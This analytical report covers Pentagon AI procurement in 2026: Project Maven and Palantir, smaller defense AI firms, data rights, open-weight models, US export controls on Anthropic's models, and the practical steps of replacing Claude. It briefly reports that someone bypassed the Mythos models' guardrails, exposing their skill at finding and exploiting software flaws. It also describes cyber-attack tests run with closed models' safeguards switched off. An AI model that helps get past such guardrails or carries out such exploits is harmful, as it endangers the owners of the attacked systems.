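The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The project's first job was to label objects in that footage. Training the model was one of several tasks from the beginning. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the team labeled data, built computing infrastructure, developed neural networks and collected users' comments all at once, while a traditional defense program would have finished each stage before starting the next.

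Google was Maven's main industry partner until 2018, when it withdrew after thousands of its employees protested working on military AI. Palantir took over Google's contract, as Toh and Mullins recount, and Microsoft, Amazon and the computer-vision company Clarifai also worked on the program. So Maven had already survived the loss of its most important AI supplier eight years before the dispute with Anthropic, though it was a much smaller program then.

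The Maven Smart System, the platform that Palantir built for the program, has since spread through the U.S. military:

- In May 2023 the Pentagon published a notice justifying a $13 million purchase of Palantir's proprietary software for Maven without competition, according to Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*.
- In May 2024 it signed a five-year contract that would extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run U.S. operations in a region or a field such as special operations (Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The first order was worth $153 million and the ceiling was $480 million.
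- In May 2025 it raised the ceiling to almost $1.3 billion. The system then had a reported 20,000 users or more. CSIS puts the 2026 figure at roughly 80,000, but only by extending Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.
- By March 2026 every combatant command used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

On 9 March 2026, days after the Pentagon formally excluded Anthropic, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in a letter that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the budget. He wanted the change made by the end of September. The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, which carried Reuters' account of the letter, said this would lock in long-term use of Palantir's targeting technology. The Pentagon's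 fiscal 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a second battle management system.

Commanders have a practical reason to like Maven. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analyzing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). An officer who once copied detections from one screen to another can now do the whole job in one place. That convenience would also make Maven hard to give up.

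Palantir owns the Maven software. Toh and Mullins object that the company licenses back to the military a platform that taxpayers paid to develop. The complaint is fair but probably overstated. Maven runs on a general Palantir platform that the company also sells to businesses, so the public presumably paid to adapt that product rather than invent it. Either way, the government has its data but can't hand Palantir's software to another contractor to take over.

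### Palantir's account of changing models

Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026) reported how Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, responded to the loss of Claude. He told CNBC on 12 March 2026 that Palantir's products used Anthropic's model and "will probably be integrated" with other developers' models later. He told Mathews the same day, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs." Palantir has since told the BBC that alternatives can replace Claude in Maven, and it describes its software as working with any model.

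In June, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, investors worried that model developers might take over Palantir's business. Karp, Palantir's CEO, replied that building a strong model is one part of the problem and making it useful inside a complex organization is a very different one, according to the Miami Herald's *Palantir CEO takes pointed shot at Anthropic*. His reply summarizes the case for intermediaries, though he stands to gain a great deal if buyers accept it.

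He has been proved partly right. ChatGPT and Grok were in use on Maven by September, and Palantir still supplied the platform. But "will probably" was a weak assurance in March, when Maven's military users had only one model available. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported at the time, citing sources, that many of Maven's prompts and workflows relied on Claude and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. The software could work with other models in principle, but someone still had to get those models approved and connect them.

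Palantir is also a willing supplier to the Pentagon, whereas Google left Maven and Anthropic held to two limits on use. Karp says the department should have "wide license" to use these products against foreign adversaries. He is less accommodating about domestic agencies, and wants technology companies to agree among themselves on what they will not do inside the United States. An intermediary can therefore have red lines too, but Karp's happen to concern domestic use.

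### Smack Technologies and EdgeRunner AI

Some of the firms between the frontier developers and the military are smaller than Palantir. Smack Technologies, founded by two former Marine special operators, and EdgeRunner AI both sell software made for military use, and their argument differs from Karp's. Palantir treats general-purpose models as good enough to swap for one another, whereas Andrew Markoff, Smack's chief executive, says that none of them can do the job he cares about. He told Defense One (*Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, 2026) that models like Claude cannot work out which munitions have to be where, at what time, and in contact with which sensors. He said this in March 2026 about the models of that time, and his company sells an alternative.

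Smack's planning tool, Omega, is meant to decide what to strike and with what, and to repair the plan when something goes wrong. Markoff described in Cerebral Valley's *Smack is Building the First Defense AI Lab for Decision Dominance* how the company trains its models. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, inside a simulated war between major powers:

1. Staff interview people with combat and planning experience and write their knowledge into the simulation, along with the physics of aircraft, sensors and weapons.
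2. They generate one scenario, and the experts go through it frame by frame, marking what would never happen in a real war.
3. Once the scenario is realistic enough, Smack creates thousands of variations on it for the models to practice on.

The expert knowledge replaces physics calculations that would take too long to run. The company has worked on plans for the next one to three months with the Marine Corps, for the next one to four days with the Air Force, and on immediate decisions with the Navy. It says Omega produces options in minutes and repairs a broken plan in seconds. Its Marine Corps prototype, finished in October 2025, reportedly cut a planning process that normally takes months to about 15 minutes. These figures describe only speed. Finding out whether the plans are as good as the ones officers make would take a war game or an exercise.

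EdgeRunner takes models that can run on a soldier's own device and adapts them for military work. With the Army's AI center, it developed EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model tuned on Army data that can run without an outside connection, according to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*. The company also claims that one of its small models matched OpenAI's since-superseded GPT-5 on four military test sets.

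Such models are appealing because troops may lose contact with distant data centers in a war, or lose the data centers themselves. Iran targeted an Amazon facility in Bahrain. Sherman Williams, an investor in defense startups, told Defense One that a model "85% as capable" that still runs on a failing network beats a better one that troops cannot reach.

Smack and EdgeRunner both noticed a change within weeks of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. After Smack delivered its prototype, the Marine Corps gave it no clear direction for months, and the budget had scheduled full production for fiscal 2027. Then, Military Times reported, the Marine Corps called several meetings about getting the software ready for combat operations in 2026. EdgeRunner had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract, which came through within weeks of the break. Its chief executive, Tyler Saltsman, said he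 could not prove that the dispute had sped it up but had "a sneaky suspicion it did." The military also told EdgeRunner that it could get Impact Level 6 approval, which allows it to handle secret data, within three months. Saltsman said this normally takes 18 months or longer.

The contracts are still small. EdgeRunner's Space Force agreement is a fixed-price, six-month deal to modernize purchasing, and it runs at Impact Level 5, according to EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents* (2026). Stone reported for Reuters in August that Smack had raised $61 million, had grown from 19 employees in April to 51, and had won two more prototype contracts, which the company valued at more than seven figures combined. Investors have moved faster than the Pentagon's buyers. For now, these firms supplement Palantir's platform more than they compete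 with it.

### A marketplace for models

If models really are interchangeable parts, a computer could choose among them for each task. *Rethinking the Role of a Systems Integrator for Artificial Intelligence* (Rebesco and Manganiello, 2024) proposes this as a "systems dis-integrator," in contrast to the systems integrator that usually assembles a defense system and picks its components. Rebesco and Manganiello argue that no model is best in general, only for a particular piece of data at a particular time.

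Companies, government teams and researchers would put their models into a shared catalog after the usual tests. An evaluation system would record each model's training data. When an agency had a satellite image to analyze, a matching engine would compare a description of the image with those records and send the image to the model most likely to do well, weighing speed, computing cost and users' past ratings. The government would pay only for successful answers.

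To keep costs down, they suggest dividing a fixed budget among all successful answers. If the budget is $100,000 a month and the models return a million successful answers, each answer earns ten cents, and a developer whose model supplied 300,000 of them gets $30,000. If the number of successful answers doubles, each earns five cents and the bill stays the same.

The scheme would fix a weakness in defense buying. The government buys most models at an agreed price, so the winning firm has little reason to improve its model until the next competition years later. The Pentagon ran contests among models for Maven, but it tested them on a fixed set of data and only every three to nine months, while an adversary can use camouflage to make a model perform worse in days.

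The marketplace suits some tasks better than others because payment depends on deciding whether a model succeeded. An analyst can confirm that a model found a tank, but judging a summary of thirty reports is much harder. The fixed budget may also drive away the developers of the most expensive models, since heavier use would lower their pay per answer while their computing costs rose. Rebesco and Manganiello want the matching rules to be public, which would help, but whoever runs the marketplace's matching engine would still hold much of the power that the integrator has now. The two co-founded Striveworks, which sells software for managing AI models, and they acknowledge an interest in how the government buys AI.

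### Dependence on the platform

The main objection to intermediaries is that they shift the government's dependence from model developers to a company like Palantir. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) reports that supporters say Palantir's software saves time and money by working with existing systems, while critics worry about lock-in, security and oversight when one company's platform holds so much military data.

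The Army's agreement with Palantir is the largest example. On 31 July 2025 the Army merged 75 contracts (15 prime and 60 related) into a single agreement that can last up to ten years. According to the U.S. Army (2025), the agreement lets the Army and other Pentagon agencies buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's commercial products but does not require them to buy any. The stated benefits are volume discounts, faster purchases and an end to reseller fees.

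These terms are good for a buyer that already wants Palantir's software, but they may be less good for competition. Suppose a license costs $100, or $80 if the Army buys at least 1,000. A thousand licenses from Palantir cost $80,000. If the Army buys 100 of them from a rival instead, the remaining 900 cost $90,000, so the Army would pay more even if the rival charged nothing. The Army's announcement gives no thresholds, and the real discounts may be much less steep. But any discount on total volume makes it harder for a small firm to win a small share of the work.

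Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) noted that the agreement also came four months after the Army canceled a planned $10 billion software competition. Feinberg's 2026 letter then put the Army in charge of future contracting with Palantir, including the Maven purchases. According to the Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI*, Palantir's share of defense revenue has grown faster than that of most comparable contractors.

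Large contract ceilings somewhat exaggerate dependence on a supplier. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, shows about $329 million obligated under the Maven contract, roughly a quarter of its ceiling. Spending is a poor measure of dependence anyway, because the difficulty of leaving Palantir would depend on how many Army units use its software for their daily work.

Three days before the Army's announcement, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the Pentagon and other agencies were looking for a way out of such arrangements. *DoD tests AI models that make it easy to switch from vendors* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, describes tests of AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI. The models were to extract data from analytics software run by contractors such as Palantir and Lockheed Martin, and they write code that moves data into another application or converts old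 programs to newer formats. Officials saw the models as leverage, since an agency that could credibly threaten to switch to a product such as Microsoft's Power BI would get better terms from Palantir.

If AI models can rebuild an agency's data connections on another platform in weeks, lock-in becomes a weaker objection to intermediaries, but the case for using them also weakens. Integration would no longer be the scarce, lasting work that justifies a long relationship with Palantir, and Karp's distinction between building a model and making it useful would become less clear. After moving its data, an agency would still have to deal with access rights, staff habits and accreditation, so it probably could not leave Maven this way yet. It could more easily use the threat of leaving in a negotiation.

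### Open interfaces, data rights and rival platforms

In May 2024, before the Army's deal, the Pentagon launched Open DAGIR (Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories), which addresses the objection. Breaking Defense's *Open DAGIR* (2024) describes its three layers. The bottom layer is data that the government owns and Palantir manages. The middle layer is proven applications that the Pentagon licenses for large numbers of users, of which Maven was the first. In the top layer, commands can ask for new applications, and companies of any size compete to build them quickly under other transaction agreements. Successful applications can move to the middle layer, and the rest can lapse.

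Under this design, a command can replace an application it dislikes without changing the foundation. The Pentagon paid Palantir $33 million for a prototype to bring other firms' software into the shared data environment. The Department of Defense's *CDAO Announces New Approach to Scaling Data, Analytics and AI Capabilities* promised that the government would keep its data rights and vendors would keep their intellectual property. About six months later, CDAO reported clear procedures for connecting outside software to Maven's data. It later bought another data service on the same principles, for exchanging information quickly between units. The office, now called the Super Intelligence Office according to Soldier Systems Daily, still supports Maven.

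Contract terms can protect a customer's own work as well as its data. In its terms for British government customers, Palantir (2026) claims no ownership of the models, code or business logic that a customer creates on its service. An agency that left could take its workflows with it, but would then have to rewrite them or find another platform that could run them. The coding models from the July 2025 tests may be most useful for that rewriting.

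Open interfaces help least at the bottom layer, the foundation on which the applications depend. Palantir runs this foundation and also sells applications, so other firms have to trust a competitor to connect theirs promptly. The government can require fair treatment in the contract, but it needs engineers who can tell a real technical delay from a deliberate one. Breaking Defense observed that the Pentagon could in theory replace Palantir as manager of the data, as operator of Maven, or both, though the official who presented the plan did not say so.

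A competing platform would be a stronger protection than any of these rules. The Joint Fires Network may be the nearest candidate, and Smack already has a contract with it. But CSIS describes it as a complement to Maven, and the Pentagon requests money for the two together. A cheaper way to test how much the military depends on Palantir would be to pay a second firm to run one command's data and workflows alongside Maven for a few months. If that firm succeeded, the Army would have a real alternative when it next negotiates a price.

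## The case for models and data under government control

If the Army paid a second firm to run a platform alongside Palantir's, it would have more bargaining power, but it would still be renting. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, and Margaret Mullins, who advised the deputy secretary of defense from 2023 to 2025, argued in October 2026 that renting leaves the military with little capacity to control or oversee the models, algorithms and data that guide its decisions in war. They want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI, starting with the data.

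They say buying from companies can save money if agencies do it well, and they don't want the government to stop. They also accept that the government would have to pay for expertise up front and tolerate some inefficiency.

### Renting and oversight

A buyer can test only what a vendor lets it see. A March 2026 Brennan Center for Justice report that Toh co-wrote describes a September 2025 Army memo that found "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and other contractors. The memo attributed them to the system's "black box" nature, which kept the Army from controlling what users could do or see. The Army says it fixed the faults immediately, so the episode is weak evidence of lasting harm, but it does show that a military customer could not control access to its own network until it investigated.

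Giving up control can also cause problems years later. Early in the F-35 fighter program, the Pentagon left maintenance to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and has since struggled to oversee repairs and control their cost. Leaving testing to vendors may be the equivalent mistake with AI. The Pentagon relied on Scale AI, which sells it language models, to develop a framework for testing such models. Independent tests matter because performance can fall sharply outside the laboratory. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent of the time in snow, compared with 84 percent for soldiers.

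*What Silicon Valley Gets Wrong About National Security* (Mullins, 2026) traces the lost capacity to earlier outsourcing. Between 1981 and 1987, the Pentagon handed almost 40,000 service jobs on military bases to contractors. Many of the contracts made the government responsible for unexpected costs, so it often paid more than its own staff would have cost. By the time the contracts ended, the Pentagon had let go of the people who knew how to do the work and could not bring it back in-house. The number of staff managing defense purchases then fell by half between 1989 and 1999.

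This is vendor lock-in without any restrictive contract term, and it could happen with AI too. But most of Mullins's examples come from shipbuilding, base services and weapons. A navy that closes a shipyard may need decades to replace it, whereas an agency can copy a published model in a day. In both cases, rebuilding a skilled staff takes years.

### Data first

It makes sense for the government to start with data, the part of an AI system that it already has and that companies cannot easily get elsewhere. Officials who ran the more established purchases in GAO's review said the government should prioritize owning data over acquiring algorithms.

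Bharat Patel, a former Army acquisition official who worked on Maven, described two cases in ChinaTalk's *Data is the Hard Part*. Maven's teams at first received a lot of footage that did not contain the targets they were looking for, and their models performed badly in operations. On another project, the Army Research Lab wanted a model that could recognize tanks in infrared images but had no such images, so it built a collection box and put it next to the sensor. Patel now works for Accenture, which sells data services to the military and sponsored the interview, but the examples are still plausible.

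The Pentagon is already doing some of this work. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), the department's AI office has connected 800 data sources that reach about 3 million users. The Defense Logistics Agency is trying to replace its scattered records with a single authoritative source.

In an essay for War on the Rocks, the founder of Mind-Alliance Systems, a wargaming and intelligence software firm, argues that open interfaces are essential but do not settle who decides what the data means, because they govern how systems connect and not how they categorize the world. Suppose one platform counts any armed boat near a convoy as hostile and another counts only boats that have changed course toward it. They will give a commander different totals from the same radar data. The Modern War Institute's *Shattering the Software Stovepipes* calls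 managing these categories and their relationships "ontology management" and lists the Maven Smart System as the Pentagon's investment in it. An agency that owned every radar record but not the definitions would have trouble moving to another platform.

### Data rights for Maven

National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) officials told GAO they had trouble with data rights for Maven, which they were trying to settle before awarding contracts. An agency has the most bargaining power at that stage because several firms want the work, and it can make the rights a condition of winning it. After the award, only one firm has what the agency needs, and that firm can set the price.

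Whether a later competition is possible depends on which parts of the system a rival could use. Suppose a company trains a model for NGA to find missile launchers in satellite images. Four things go into the result:

- the images, which the government usually owns
- the labels that mark where the launchers are
- the trained model
- the software and documentation that connect it to the analysts' screens

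If NGA may share the images, labels and documentation used to train a model, a rival can train its own model and offer it at the next competition, even if the company that built the current model keeps it. If that company owns the labels, every rival has to make new ones. NGA's contract with Enabled Intelligence, which the agency called its largest data-labeling effort, is worth up to about $700 million. Few firms would pay for labels themselves just to enter a competition, so NGA could get only one serious bid.

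Maven's managers learned some of this from experience. The Pentagon first funded the program without well-defined requirements because it wanted results quickly, and officials then found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries. They have since written more specific contract terms on data ownership and data rights. Missing data rights had already lowered readiness and raised upkeep costs for the Pentagon's weapons.

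Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who started Maven, thought the government worried too much about owning intellectual property, which he called an "overstated matter" (Sankar and Hart, *A brave Marine colonel took on the Pentagon*). Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon came to Maven with products in which they had already invested billions of dollars, and Cukor asked why a company would hand those over. Shyam Sankar has an interest in this argument as Palantir's chief technology officer, but Cukor's point is a good one, since demanding the whole product would probably drive suppliers away.

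Sankar and Hart also write that the companies did not own the government's data. So the two sides mostly disagree about rights to what a company makes during the contract, such as labels, definitions and a model tuned on government data. NGA could insist on rights to this work and still let vendors keep their general products.

### Open-weight models on government computers

An open-weight model is the easiest kind for an agency to control, because the agency can test it on its own tasks, train it further on its own data and keep it until the agency decides to change. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that a government with such a model does not depend on a vendor's policies, finances or security clearances.

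Emil Michael called open-source models "a new effort here at the department" when he explained the May 2026 agreements (Breaking Defense, 2026). To Vima's *Top AI Companies Agree to Pentagon Deals for Classified Work* reported that the agreement with Nvidia covers its open Nemotron models.

The Energy Department has a fuller version of the arrangement. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that Reflection will supply models that the department can customize with its own data, for research projects that run on the department's computers. The models are meant to serve all of the department's 17 national laboratories.

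In Federal News Network's *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026), Roslyn Layton favors open weights for oversight because the government can inspect the models, test them for bias and make sure they follow the rules of engagement. This is partly true. With the weights, government engineers can run as many tests as they like without telling the developer, and can change the model's behavior by training it further. But the weights do not show what data the developer used, and nobody can yet work out from them why a model gave a particular answer.

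An agency can protect itself against a remote shutdown without open weights. The Pentagon's copy of Claude was a closed model that Anthropic could not switch off. Open weights also let an agency retrain the model and move it to another host, if the license allows it. They don't guarantee a successor, because a developer can publish one model and keep the next one closed, leaving the agency with an aging model.

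### A design that treats models as replaceable parts

Wei and Shu propose that the state keep control of the system around the model, though commercial models can still do the analysis. Their aim, which they call "decision sovereignty," is for the state to keep authority over which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets each task, which version runs, what the system refuses or escalates, what it records, and who gives final approval.

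The design has six layers. In the table, the last column applies them to the analyst who wants a summary of thirty field reports.

| Layer | Function | In the analyst's case |
|---|---|---|
| Input and provenance | Records where data came from and how reliable it is | Marks each report with its source |
| Analytical models | Produce summaries, warnings or options | Any suitable model writes the summary |
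| Orchestration | Chooses the model, handles failures and puts outputs into a common format | Sends the job to another model if the first is unavailable |
| Constraint and review | Applies the government's own rules | Sends a summary that names a possible target to a reviewer |
| Authorization | Requires a person's approval for serious actions | Keeps the summary from triggering a strike by itself |
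| Audit and rollback | Logs the model, version, prompts and human changes | Lets an investigator trace an error and restore an earlier version |

In this design, companies may supply the models, but the government owns the rest of the logic, above all the orchestration and the rules. Palantir's platform already checks permissions, routes requests and keeps records, so the design differs from Maven mainly in who controls the software. If the government owned these layers, it could replace Palantir as well as Anthropic.

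The common format keeps downstream software from depending on how one model formats its output. If a targeting tool expects a location, a confidence score and a source, each new model needs only a converter that produces those three fields. Wei and Shu also want "degraded modes," rules for carrying on when a model is unavailable or lacks approval. A system that stops may be safer than one that continues unchecked, but its users still need another way to work. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The Pentagon's classified systems would have done badly on that test in February 2026, when they had only one frontier model available.

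Wei and Shu have not built or tested their proposed design, and they keep the details of their own method secret, so nobody else can check how well it would work. A common format may lose useful information, such as a model's explanation of its uncertainty. If a developer has trained its model to refuse certain requests, the government's rules cannot make it answer. The orchestration layer can only send the request to another model, and a good enough one may not exist.

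### Governments that buy abroad

An allied government that buys American AI depends on both an American company and the US government. On 12 June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before it could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models.

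According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic then removed access for all users, including Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. They cite reports that someone had bypassed the models' guardrails, exposing the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws.

The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June the department dropped Mythos' license requirement for a list of named organizations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that the department then withdrew the controls entirely. International users regained access to Fable on 1 July.

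The legal step was more significant than the interruption. Earlier controls had covered chips and, briefly, model weights, but this one covered the use of a model running on someone else's computers. Whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export is unsettled. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) called the control "a significant new application" of the department's powers. The head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). So the department could cut off allied governments without a formal review by the officials who manage those alliances.

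Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey in Britain, think that almost no government can respond by building its own frontier models. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for such models, and the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The two recommend cheaper kinds of control:

| What a government can buy | Rough cost |
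|---|---|
| Computers at home that run open-weight or licensed models for sensitive work | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Legal control over data, and the power to audit AI systems | Modest |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

Their main practical advice is to have a fallback and test it regularly. Organizations should have at least two independent suppliers, an open-weight model, and enough computers to run the fallback at the required scale. They should store the weights themselves, because a government can close a download site or a hosting service as easily as it can close a developer's service. A defense ministry could follow this advice by switching off its American model for a day every few months, doing the same work on the local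 one, and recording any problems.

Part of the advice doesn't suit NATO members. Woodward and Rogoyski would prefer the two suppliers to be in different producer countries, but they identify only the United States and China as producers. A NATO defense ministry is very unlikely to choose a Chinese company as its second supplier. It would more likely have two American suppliers, and a single letter from the US government could cut off both, so the local fallback matters more.

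Allies already depend on American firms for military software:

- **NATO** bought a version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in March 2025 for the command that runs its operations.
- **The United Kingdom's** defense ministry gave Palantir a three-year contract worth about £240 million at the end of 2025, without a competition.
- **France's** domestic intelligence agency renewed its contract with Palantir for three years in December 2025.

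Replacing the model would not end this dependence, because NATO would still run its operations on Palantir's platform. Wei and Shu suggest that allies could use different models as long as they agreed on common rules for logging, data sources and human approval. They could then share results without all relying on the same developer.

Britain has taken steps toward the approach Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British firms has been building an open-weight national model. But Britain has no frontier developer of its own, since the American company Alphabet owns London-based Google DeepMind. Britain's main public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is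 mainly diplomatic, and that it should seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.

France has a domestic alternative in Mistral, which publishes open-weight models. The French armed forces ministry announced an agreement with the company in January 2026. After the June directive, President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

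One short episode is weak evidence for a large spending program, as Woodward and Rogoyski partly concede. They also do not name any allied military system that stopped working. Their best reply is the history of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it afterwards. Despite decades of alliance, Europe built its own system, Galileo, because it could not fully rely on American assurances.

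### The gap between open and closed models

Grogan claims that open models have reached the frontier, but the best comparison that Woodward and Rogoyski cite suggests that they have not done so in cyber operations. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, against leading closed models.

In 41 tasks that asked models to exploit flaws in a web browser's code engine, the most serious result was running code of the model's own choosing. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best closed models did it on about 20 tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged step 28.5, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary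 customers would have got weaker results from those models. The comparison is fairer for a military customer, which might well negotiate looser safeguards.

The test provides little evidence about office work, where the gap may not matter. Woodward and Rogoyski note that sorting security logs, deciding which software to patch first and reviewing code often don't need a frontier model. Summarizing thirty field reports probably doesn't need one either.

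The Pentagon has an extra difficulty because Kimi K3 is Chinese. In July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. An American agency that ruled out those models would have to rely on whatever open-weight models Nvidia, Reflection and other American developers publish.

### Computing and staff

Running a large model requires expensive hardware as well as a copy of its weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Just storing them would take at least 14 chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, and Moonshot recommends using 64 or more chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, 64 chips cost about $2 million to $3 million.

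The hardware for one copy of a model is cheap by defense standards, but the cost grows with the number of users and with the secure buildings, power and spare capacity that a classified service needs. A model for a few hundred analysts is a modest purchase, while one for the 1.7 million people who have used GenAI.mil is a much bigger project. Officials at the Army's Project Linchpin, which builds AI infrastructure, told GAO that government buyers often budget for training a model and overlook the infrastructure needed to run it.

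Renting can be expensive too. Proposals for AI in the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle included license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army refused. At such prices, an agency that could build even part of the system itself would save money or at least have more leverage in negotiations.

The most serious objection is the shortage of experts, because agencies that lack the staff to buy AI well are hardly ready to run it. Officials at all five agencies in GAO's review said that limited access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers made it hard to buy AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to write criteria for choosing among bidders, and a cybersecurity program at the Department of Homeland Security reported delays.

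Mullins would answer that this is a reason to hire engineers, since the government needs them whether it builds or buys. Maven offers some support, because its managers assembled teams of computer scientists, software engineers, testers and security experts to guide their purchases. But those teams served one prominent program. To copy them across the Pentagon, the government would have to compete with AI companies for the same people, and Mullins does not explain how it would recruit them.

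### Government control for critical functions only

The most practical reply to all three objections is that the government needs to run its own models only for critical functions. Woodward and Rogoyski, who cite the Tony Blair Institute for a similar view, think domestic computing matters for those functions and that copying the frontier is neither feasible nor necessary for most countries. The Pentagon could keep renting ChatGPT to draft memos and answer questions about regulations, and keep a tested model on its own machines for intelligence summaries in wartime. This would take fewer chips and engineers than running all its models itself.

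This works well for jobs that are critical but undemanding. It works less well for cyber operations, which are critical and where the July tests found a large gap. For those, the government would have to rent the best model and keep a weaker one in reserve, accepting that it would be less capable if it lost access to the best one.

The set of critical functions is also likely to grow. Croxton reported in September that the Pentagon was using Maven for logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budget data as well as intelligence and operations. A budgeting tool that a few analysts are trying out may become critical once a command uses it to plan fuel deliveries. An agency that wants to limit government control to critical functions would have to review its list of them every year or so, preferably before each contract comes up for renewal.

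## How easily one model can be replaced by another

An agency that rents the best model and keeps a weaker one in reserve assumes it can move its work from one to the other when it has to. Agencies that contract with several developers or count on Palantir to change the model behind its software make the same assumption. The Pentagon tested the assumption in 2026 by moving its classified work off Claude.

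### The steps of a replacement

Replacing a model on a classified network takes six steps, and only the installation is reliably quick.

| Step | What the agency does | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Accredit | Gets security approval for the new model | Slow: 18 months or longer in the past, reportedly under three since March 2026 |
| Install | Loads the approved model and connects the platform to it | Quick: minutes |
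| Rewrite prompts and tools | Adapts instructions, automated tasks and code written for the old model | Quick for simple questions, slow for elaborate workflows |
| Retest | Checks the new model's answers in each application | Depends on the number of applications |
| Retrain users | Teaches staff the new model's habits and mistakes | Slow for the heaviest users |
| Clear subcontractors | Finds the old model in contractors' software and removes it | Slow: the Pentagon's own deadline fell seven months after the break |

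"It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. That seems right for installation. An analyst who only wants a summary of thirty field reports can probably reuse a prompt in ChatGPT with small changes. Most of the other work in switching comes from what people have built around the old model.

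Users had built several of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Pentagon developers also stood to lose agents they had created to sift through large amounts of data.

Replacing Claude could have been harder for the Pentagon. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent working on its own. Claude sat on top of existing software, appeared only in certain places and could not launch a weapon. An agent that carries out many steps by itself has more connections to other systems, and each has to be rebuilt when the model is replaced. The Pentagon now wants more agents, so its next replacement may well be harder.

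A defense official told Defense One (2026) that the military had spent hundreds of hours training Claude. The official argued that a model that has processed a command's combat data for long enough will outperform a rival. The command would keep that data if it switched models, but how much of the other work carried over would depend on what the official meant by training. If staff had adjusted the model itself, they would have to start again with ChatGPT. If they had mostly collected good examples and refined their instructions, they could reuse much of that work.

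Users also have to adjust. They learn by trial and error which prompts work poorly and which answers need checking. Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to trust machines too much), worries that staff will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Errors could therefore rise for a while even if the new model is better.

Clearing a model from subcontractors' systems is also slow because a company may not know that it uses the model. Suppose a shipbuilder uses a document-search tool whose maker rents Claude from a cloud company. The shipbuilder has no contract with Anthropic and may not know that the tool runs on Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes this problem. The Pentagon's chief information officer signed a removal order on 2 April, and the Air Force issued its own version,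 less than a page long, on 21 May. The Air Force Research Laboratory did not write to its contractors until 9 July, more than three months after the first order. It gave them until 1 August to report every use of Anthropic's products and until 1 September to remove them.

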